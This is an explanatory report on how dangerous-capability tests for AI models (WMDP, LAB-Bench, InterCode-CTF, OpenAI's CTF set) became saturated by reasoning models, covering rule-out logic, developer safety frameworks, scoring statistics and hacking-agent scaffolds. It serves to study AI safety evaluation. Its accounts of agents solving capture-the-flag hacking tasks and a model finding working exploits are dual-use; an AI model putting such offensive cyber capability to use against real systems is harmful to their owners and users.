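# Saturation of early dangerous capability tests by reasoning models, and the tests that replaced them

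## How a test score becomes a safety decision, and what saturation means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. AI developers run these tests during training and before release, and use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Most of the tests in use in late 2024 were at most two years old. Academics and developers had written them with models such as GPT-4 in mind, and for a while models did poorly on them. A test is saturated when it no longer gives useful information about stronger models. Between late 2024 and 2026, reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, saturated one test after another.

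These tests differ from alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by Carter Musheno from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the capability question as what a model would enable a particular actor to accomplish. Musheno compares the actor's existing resources, such as money, training or a laboratory, to rungs on a ladder. AI can add rungs, but how much that matters depends on how many were missing. The same model may do little for a novice without equipment and a good deal for a well-funded team. A quiz score is at best a proxy for how much a model would help a given actor.

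### The policies and their thresholds

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have written policies for what should follow from test results. All three policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The original framework of December 2023 also had Low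 and Medium levels, so OpenAI's verdicts on its 2024 models use those words. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework again by August 2026.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. ASL-2 was for models of that time and ASL-3 was for models that could assist in making dangerous weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It also promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the ASL label only for safeguards already in place and lists four thresholds, none of them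 for cyberattacks: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the name Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also had a lower tier for some risks, called Tracked Capability Levels. Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to check how close a model is to these levels. For the critical levels, it also sets an alert threshold, placed so that staff notice a model approaching one before the next full assessment.

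### Ruling out and ruling in

Early safety decisions relied mostly on low test scores. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the reasoning that a model that cannot do well on a biology quiz can hardly help someone build a biological weapon. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

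A test that serves this purpose is a rule-out test. It is deliberately easier than causing the harm, so any model capable of the harm should pass, and failure is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. Passing doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, because many harmless kinds of knowledge are enough to pass. A rule-in test is harder and closer to the harm itself, so passing it is evidence that the model has reached the threshold. Failing it is only weak evidence of safety, since the testers may not have elicited the model's full ability.

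The policies rely heavily on ruling out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. If the model exceeds them, the group can ask for "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies, before deciding. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed release under ASL-2 safeguards only on that condition. A model that scores above the cutoff on a rule-out test may or may not have crossed the capability threshold, but the developer has lost its easiest argument that the model hasn't.

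OpenAI's Astra model went through both stages within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it tightened its controls on that ground alone. In later expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore placed Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

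### What goes into a score

A rule-out argument depends on how hard testers tried to make the model succeed. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers a test score just as ignorance does. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that produces refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, alongside snapshots with the usual safety training. Anthropic used the best score from any snapshot.

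The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, prompts, memory and repeated turns, matters as much. OpenAI's (2024) system card for the reasoning model o1 describes METR's tests of the model on multi-step computer tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by selecting among six options at each step. With this scaffold, o1 beat the result Sonnet had achieved with the simple one and roughly matched people given two hours per attempt. Even so, METR thought around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools wrongly. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance on one test of AI research skill when given an experimental scaffold. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound on what a model can do.

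Then there is the number of tries. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

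1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. A score that credits any success in 12 attempts therefore counts a task the model usually fails as nearly solved. Even with a 5% chance per attempt, the figure is 46%.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a model solves one fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, its single-attempt average and its pass@12 are both 20%. A model with a one-in-five chance on every task has the same single-attempt average, but its pass@12 would be 93%. Converting between the two scores therefore requires the results for each task. Whether twelve attempts is a fair allowance depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a computer quickly learns whether an attempt has worked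 and can easily try again. Someone in a laboratory with twelve different sets of instructions has no easy way to find the good one, which makes a high k harder to justify in biology.

Model scores are usually compared with an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same test. The baseline can be an average, a median, a high percentile or the consensus of several experts, and a model can be above one of these and below another. The comparison also depends on how long the experts had, whether they could search the internet, and whether one human attempt is measured against the model's best of twelve.

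Refusals, poor scaffolds and too few attempts all lower a score. Contamination, where test questions or answers are in the training data or available to the model during the test, usually raises it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. For a rule-out test, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. A score raised by contamination causes a false alarm and wastes the developer's time, but a score lowered by bad prompting gives false reassurance, and the developer may release a model it should have held back.

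### Tests from before the first reasoning model

The tests in this generation all came out before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. They are sometimes loosely called "pre-2024" tests, though WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, appeared in March 2024, and LAB-Bench, which includes questions about laboratory protocols, appeared in July 2024.

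Developers train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful attempts at a great many problems. Over time the model learns to refine its line of thought, try a different strategy when one fails, and recognise its own mistakes. These habits help with hard science questions and hacking puzzles, where a first guess is often wrong but the model can notice the error. The older tests left no room for this improvement. LAB-Bench was two months old when o1-preview scored 75% on its protocol questions, against about 79% for experts with internet access, according to Transformer.

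Reasoning training also sped up releases. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now unlock new abilities with less training than before, and so released better models more often. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower investigations as an occasional check on them. That plan is reasonable, but it relies most on the kind of test that saturates first.

### Three things that can run out

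Developers use "saturated" for at least three situations, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose experts average 70 on a 100-question test, and the developer has decided beforehand that any model scoring under 50 is safely below the threshold.

A model that scores 55 has passed the rule-out line, so the test can no longer help show that the model is safe to release. The test can still measure progress, because the model is 15 points below the experts and 45 below the maximum. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Opus 4.6, though on tests of AI research rather than weapons. The model had about reached the scores that the company had set in advance for ruling out its next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic ruled the threshold out anyway, mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks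 and on an internal survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace such a researcher with the scaffolds then available or soon to come, although some thought it might with powerful enough tooling. The judgement may well have been right, but it is softer evidence than a score, and it came from employees of the company that wanted to release the model.

At 75, the model has passed the expert baseline. The remaining 25 points are enough to tell a stronger model from a weaker one, so the test can still track progress. But the score no longer supports the argument that a malicious user would do better to ask a specialist. How much that matters depends on how much of the specialist's skill the questions capture. OpenAI argued in 2024 that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because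 that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. If that is so, a model can outscore specialists on a written test while a novice who uses it still can't do the laboratory work.

At a score of 98, the test can no longer distinguish this model from its successor, and the last two errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If it is a rule-out test, it had already stopped being able to rule out the capability at 50. On a hard rule-in test, however, a near-perfect score would be the strongest evidence available that the model has the capability. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench might have counted as such evidence if OpenAI had been sure that the model had not seen the answers.

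The three can happen in a different order. A developer can set its threshold above the expert average, or move it. If a model reaches Google's alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. That is sensible when the old threshold was too cautious, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that was the reason or whether Google moved the threshold because a model had crossed it.

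### Why a pass stops counting

An example with invented figures shows how saturation affects the evidence a test provides. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A dangerous model passes the test 99% of the time. As the test saturates, that rate stays the same, but harmless models pass more often.

| | Harmless models pass 5% of the time | Harmless models pass 95% of the time |
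|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 100 dangerous models | 99 | 99 |
| Passes among the 900 harmless models | 45 | 855 |
| Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | 69% | 10% |
| Chance that a model which failed is dangerous | 0.1% | 2% |

In the left-hand column, 99 of the 144 models that passed are dangerous, or 69%, so a pass is a serious warning. In the right-hand column, 99 of 954 are, or about 10%, and the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The test is equally sensitive in both columns, since dangerous models pass at the same rate, but in the right-hand column harmless models pass about as often as dangerous ones.

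In the right-hand column, failing the test still cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%, so the logic of the rule-out test holds. But only 46 models in 1,000 fail, so evaluators can almost never use it.

A rule-in test has the opposite profile. Suppose 40% of dangerous models pass it, but only 1% of harmless ones do. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 82%, while a failure lowers it only to 6%. Replacing an old rule-out test with a much harder one therefore helps the developer detect dangerous models, but does less to restore the developer's ability to show that a model is safe.

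Once a pass carries no information, the decision rests on what the developer believed before the test. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests on their own do not support a strong argument that the risk is high. In May 2025, the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold.

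This kind of precaution works while the safeguards are affordable, and Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. It becomes harder at higher capability levels. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and a company will want stronger evidence for that than a test nearly every new model passes. Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026: the ambiguity of such evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and upper-level requirements that it doubted a company could meet alone.

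Better tests would be the obvious remedy, but there are too few of them. In 2024, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, named this shortage the "evals gap", meaning the difference between the evaluations that safety decisions require and the evaluations that exist. Part of the gap exists because studies take time. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the ambiguity in biology, but the results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

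## WMDP and other multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Researchers from several universities, the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio released it in March 2024, when developers kept most tests of this kind private. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) puts the cost of developing it at more than $200,000. A computer can mark it, and by 2025 it was among the three public biology tests that AI developers reported most often. The best scores have risen to around 90%, but reasoning models account for less of that rise than one might expect, because GPT-4 already scored well above the human baseline.

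### Writing about weapons without giving instructions

The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. The current biology and chemistry parts have 1,273 and 408 questions, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey for the research group Epoch AI. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions on what the attacker might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

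A public list of good questions and answers about weapons could itself help an attacker. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general science, instructions for weapons, and advanced knowledge between the two. They wrote questions only for the middle level, on subjects that are prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or one component of it. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then examined every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

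The filtering limits what a score can show. Li and colleagues wrote that their questions on the construction stage of a biological attack mostly cover what a low-skilled person can readily find online. To check whether the public questions still tracked the more dangerous material, they tested two open models on 122 biology questions they had removed and kept private. The models scored about the same on both sets. This is decent evidence that the filtering did not spoil the test as a measure of knowledge, but since both sets were quizzes, it is no evidence about what a person could do with that knowledge.

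### A test of forgetting

Li and colleagues also wanted WMDP to measure unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and a user with a clever enough prompt may still get at it. Their own method, called CUT, retrains the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

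The first penalty is small when the model processes hazardous text as a novice would. The researchers represented this as a direction in the model's internal activations. To find it, they recorded the activations when they told the model that it was a novice in a subject and when they told it that it was an expert, and took the difference. The second penalty is small when the model processes ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, as it did before. The number α sets the balance between the two penalties.

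On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also damaged ordinary knowledge of virology, where Zephyr's score dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%. Further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost cyber knowledge, so the method offers little protection for models whose weights anyone can download.

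WMDP can still measure unlearning in models with high scores, long after it has stopped distinguishing new models from one another. A model that starts at 91% can lose 66 percentage points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the steps of making a weapon. WMDP is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. They suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, for instance by biosecurity experts, but did not specify the threshold.

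### Scores before and after reasoning models

Li and colleagues compared models with GPT-4 and with guessing, but published no human baseline. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from the AI company xAI, gives human baselines of 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry, but none for cyber. xAI took these figures from earlier work and warned that they probably understate what specialists would score on questions in their own field. Ho and Berg's chart uses a biology baseline from a 2025 benchmarking study by Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND.

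The table below shows the baselines, Li and colleagues' GPT-4 results, and scores from three model cards: the Grok 4.20 card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Human baseline | 61% | 43% | none |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 91% | 90% | 91% |
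| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

In biology, GPT-4 already scored 57 points above guessing, and the best Grok score since then is about nine points higher. Even the small Zephyr-7B beat the human baseline in biology, and it did so by one point in chemistry. The comparison with experts therefore offered no reassurance even when the test came out, six months before the first reasoning model.

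In contrast to biology, chemistry rose by 30 points and cyber by 39 from GPT-4 to Grok 4.20. A likely reason is that many cyber questions favor models that can reason before they answer. In the first version, 1,090 of the 2,225 cyber questions involved reading program code or the contents of network traffic. Most of the biology questions test knowledge, and a long chain of thought cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

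Reasoning training accounts for only part of these gains. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and developers improved their non-reasoning models for another eighteen months before o1-preview. The test conditions also changed. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the four letters GPT-4 rated most probable as its answer, so it could not reason before answering, and they used the longer first version of the test.

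Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) includes results for some of the models released between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Justen ran 27 models, the latest being OpenAI's o3, ten times each on eight biology tests. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference overall, although the built-in reasoning modes of newer models usually helped. Scores on the biology part of WMDP levelled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign that the test was saturated and contained mistakes.

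### Why the scale ends early

Guessing distorts the bottom of the scale more than the top. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

After correcting for random guessing, a score of 91% means knowing about 88% of the answers, while the human chemistry baseline of 43% means knowing only about 24%. The true human figure may be lower still, because anyone who can rule out one or two options guesses better than chance. The models easily beat people who mostly didn't know the answers, which fits xAI's warning that the people tested were not specialists in each question's subject.

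Flaws in the answer key limit how high a model can score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the key is wrong on 5% of questions and accepts only one of two defensible answers on another 8%. A model that knew everything would miss all of the first group and about half of the second, scoring about 91%. Li and colleagues gave no error rate for WMDP, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether Grok 4.20 missed 9% of the biology questions because it lacked knowledge or because the key was flawed. New experts could find out by reviewing the questions on which strong models from different companies choose the same "wrong" option.

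Contamination can push a score above this limit. A model that has seen the key in its training data will reproduce the key's mistakes and get credit for them, so a score of 97% in the invented example would be a reason to suspect contamination. This is a risk for WMDP, which has been online since March 2024. The pretraining data for Grok 4.5 runs to January 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). Li and colleagues also pointed out a milder form of the problem. They drew many biology questions from open-access papers that were probably already in the training data, so a model could answer from memory without understanding the subject. They suggested writing questions from papers published after a model's training cutoff.

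### What a few points are worth

Grok 4.6 is the newer model, yet it scored 90.0% in biology against 90.9% for Grok 4.5, and 85.3% against 87.3% in chemistry. The usual estimate of the random error in a score s on n questions is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 1,273 biology questions and scores near 90%, the standard error is about 0.8 points for each model and 1.2 points for the difference between two models. A difference has to exceed roughly twice that, 2.3 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap is 0.9 points, or about 11 questions. Chemistry has only 408 questions, so the margin is 4.7 points, and the two-point gap, about eight questions, is also well within it. Neither result shows that Grok 4.6 knows less than its predecessor.

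Scores on the cyber questions fell from 91% for Grok 4.20 in April to 83.2% for Grok 4.5 in July, then rose to 90.1% for Grok 4.6 in August. With about 2,000 questions, the margin of error is about two points, so chance cannot explain a seven-point swing. Grok 4.5 was the first of a new family of models and may have been weaker in this subject, or xAI may have changed how it ran the test. The model cards do not include an explanation. The swing is nearly as large as the nine-point gap between Grok 4.20's score and a perfect score.

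The formula assumes that the two models answered different questions, but they answered the same ones. A developer with results for each question could make a better comparison. If the models disagreed on only 11 biology questions and the same model was right on all 11, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. If they disagreed on 101 and split them 56 to 45, the totals would still differ by 11 questions, but that would be almost no evidence of a real difference. xAI's cards give only the totals.

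A small gain in score can also reflect a large drop in real mistakes. If errors in the answer key limit a perfect model to 92%, then going from 88% to 91% removes three quarters of the model's real mistakes. But no one can make that argument for WMDP without knowing its limit.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, applied a similar statistical test to 60 language-model benchmarks. They called a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest level observed. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60. Benchmarks with more questions held up better, but keeping the test data private made little difference. Their definition leaves out human performance and risk, so a safety team can use it only to check whether top scores on a test like WMDP have plateaued.

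### Epoch AI's survey of eight developers

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published on biological risk evaluations. They found evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common public sets were the Virology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses; parts of LAB-Bench, including its questions on laboratory protocols; and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP.

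Ho and Berg judged that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated and that only the virology test was not. They also found the virology test much more informative than the other two, because its questions target practical know-how that is hard to find online. They thought LAB-Bench somewhat artificial, though it at least imitates research tasks. WMDP seemed to them closer to a science quiz, with textbook-like questions on generally hazardous subjects. They suspected that this came from its origins in unlearning research. That seems right, because checking whether a model has lost its knowledge of a subject requires questions that cover the subject, and it hardly matters whether they resemble laboratory work.

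Their survey also explains why developers kept running tests that were no longer informative. Public question sets are the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. Anthropic ran ten biological evaluations on Claude Opus 4, but because many such tests are private, outsiders could not tell how a rival's model would have done on them. Ho and Berg complained that even the scoring ranges were sometimes missing. In mid-2025, outsiders therefore had little basis for comparing models on the tests that might still have separated them.

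### Two readings of the ceiling

Near-perfect scores could mean that hazardous textbook knowledge is no longer a barrier for attackers, who can ask a model instead of studying for years or finding a knowledgeable accomplice. The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) defends a strong form of this view and argues that analysts overrate hands-on "tacit" knowledge as a barrier. Li and colleagues made a more careful case for testing knowledge. They conceded that equipment and materials may be the greater constraint today, but argued that laboratory automation and outsourcing could ease it and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

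Under the other interpretation, the scores are weak evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Much of what WMDP covers was already online, so a model that knows it may only save an attacker some searching. Small models can also do well on multiple-choice questions. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of ordinary bioengineering, GPT-oss-20B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions, close to several of the largest models. Models with similar scores could still differ in how closely their explanations matched those of the experts.

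There is little direct evidence on whether a model's quiz scores predict how much it helps people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) noted in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that it was still unclear whether models help novices, despite rising benchmark scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare, and mostly very small or short.

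A high score is more alarming if would-be attackers lack knowledge than if they lack laboratory skill. WMDP can't show which they lack, because a model would get the same score in either case. The second reading fits WMDP better, given how its questions were filtered, but it is not reassuring. Ho and Berg reached a similar position on biological tests in general. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule out the danger either.

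### Who still reports WMDP

xAI, which had published no biological evaluations when Ho and Berg did their survey, put WMDP in its Grok 4 card two months later and was still reporting it in August 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, names WMDP among the benchmarks it updates to match the consensus of biosecurity experts. xAI uses the test to measure dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and switches off its safeguards to do so.

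xAI has changed how it interprets the scores. In the Grok 4 card, it called the model's biological ability its area of highest concern, mainly because Grok 4 had beaten experts on tests of virology and laboratory protocols, and it added filters for weapons-related requests for the same reason. It also cautioned that a high score means greater capability to enable weapons development but not necessarily greater risk. By July 2026, Grok 4.5 had scored higher than Grok 4 on WMDP's biology questions, yet xAI described its dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". It said much the same of Grok 4.6, adding that this indicated limited help for someone who already had training.

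The Grok 4.6 card does not state the thresholds. If one of them applies to WMDP biology, it must be above 90%, where errors in the answer key may affect scores more than knowledge does, and a model could stay below it no matter how much biology it knew. If the thresholds apply only to the other tests, the WMDP score does not affect the verdict.

Developers could also prune the old tests down to the questions that still work. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many tasks in the biology benchmarks they studied no longer helped to tell models apart, but a set of difficult ones still did, and recent progress was concentrated there. Before pruning WMDP, developers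 would need to audit its answer key. Grok 4.6 missed about 127 of the 1,273 biology questions. If the key were wrong on 5% of the 1,273, as in the invented example, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on 64. Half of the questions that appear hardest might then seem hard only because the official answer is wrong.

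## High-school hacking challenges in InterCode-CTF and OpenAI's three-level set

WMDP's cyber questions test what a model knows about hacking, while a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests whether it can use that knowledge to recover a hidden flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of AI agents on such challenges, describes a 2025 collection of more than 10,000 security test items on which models' knowledge did not translate into skill at attack or defence. CTF challenges are also easy to mark, since a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

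Two early sets had high-school-level challenges. InterCode-CTF is public, and OpenAI assembled the other from public challenges for its own safety testing. Results on the two came out two days apart in December 2024. An agent running mostly on GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, while OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, scored 46% on the high-school challenges in OpenAI's set.

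### InterCode-CTF and its early scores

John Yang and colleagues introduced InterCode-CTF in *InterCode* (2023), a paper on evaluating models with code that they can run and correct. They took its 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag to find. The model works inside a container, an isolated Linux environment where a destructive command cannot harm a real computer. It reads the output of each command before choosing the next. The easiest tasks take little more than searching through files, and the hardest are at about the level of a junior security professional.

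GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023 and struggled when a task needed several steps of investigation. In March 2024, Google DeepMind left out some tasks and reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the remaining 81. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 tasks solved with EnIGMA, a scaffold that lets a model operate interactive programs.

These percentages have different denominators. When Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI hacking abilities, ran the test later that year, it dropped 15 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes amount to 85% of the remaining tasks, and the published score understated how close the test already was to its limit.

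### How Palisade reached 81 of 85

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, suspected that earlier testers had not got the best out of their models. They began with the set-up that came with the test, which allowed the model ten actions per task, showed it only its last five actions and their results, and cut off each result after 500 characters. With one attempt per task, o1-preview solved 49 of the 85 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26.

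This is the cleanest comparison of a reasoning model with older models on this test, and the reasoning model did better. Its lead over GPT-4o is too large to be chance. Its nine-task lead over GPT-4 is less certain, because it is within the margin of error, which is about 13 tasks for a difference between two models on 85 tasks.

The researchers then allowed ten attempts per task. GPT-4 rose to 53 tasks solved and GPT-4o to 43, so GPT-4 with ten attempts did better than o1-preview with one. They did not give o1-preview ten attempts because of the cost. The gains were much smaller than they would be if every task were equally hard for a model and its attempts were independent. In that case GPT-4o, which solved 31% on one attempt, would have solved 97% over ten, but it solved 51%. It failed about half the tasks on all ten attempts in this set-up, and more attempts alone would probably not have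 helped much.

Changing the scaffold helped far more. The researchers let the model see its full history and longer outputs, installed the software it kept trying to use, and made it give commands in a fixed format. They also used ReAct prompting, in which the model writes a thought before each action. GPT-4o then solved 83% of the tasks with ten turns per task.

The final version allowed 30 turns and five attempts, with o1-preview writing a plan partway through each attempt and GPT-4o still doing the rest. It solved 81 tasks. A more elaborate method, which tried five candidate commands at every step and followed up the most promising, did no better.

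The table compares the final agent with GPT-4's original results by task type. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, forensics means recovering hidden data from files, and binary exploitation means attacking a running program through a flaw in it.

| Type of task | GPT-4 (2023) | Palisade's agent (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
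| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 81 of 85 |

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which parts of the agent mattered, changing one part at a time and repeating the test.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
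|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed format for commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini thinks and acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Two runs of the same agent could easily differ by two or three tasks, so the middle rows are weak evidence of which part helped more. The last two rows show larger effects. Removing the fixed format reduced the number of solved tasks by eight, four times the drop from removing the reasoning model.

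The agent still solved 93% of the tasks with GPT-4o as planner and no reasoning model involved, so better scaffolding was enough to saturate InterCode-CTF. This may be less of an exception to the pattern of saturation by reasoning models than it looks, because ReAct makes a model think before it acts, which is close to what reasoning models learn to do in training.

### Tuning and contamination

The 95% probably overstates how the agent would do on fresh challenges of the same difficulty. Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent over several weeks while studying its failures on the same 85 tasks, and they chose which software to install by seeing what it tried to use. They report no final check on unseen tasks. An attacker would also adapt their tools to the target, so this tuning is legitimate for finding out what a model can be made to do, but it makes the score weaker evidence of general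 skill.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) took a different shortcut. It built another agent for InterCode-CTF and, to save money, ran o1-preview only on the tasks that GPT-4-Turbo had failed, because of signs that o1 could readily solve the others. Adding the two sets of successes gives a combined score for two models with extra attempts, which is at least as high as o1-preview would have scored alone.

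Palisade also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have memorized flags from its training data. Palisade's results were far above earlier ones, and an agent running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. The researchers therefore told their agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of the nine came within one or two turns, which they took as a sign that those tasks were simple. Memorization could also explain the quick answers, unless they were obvious from the task descriptions.

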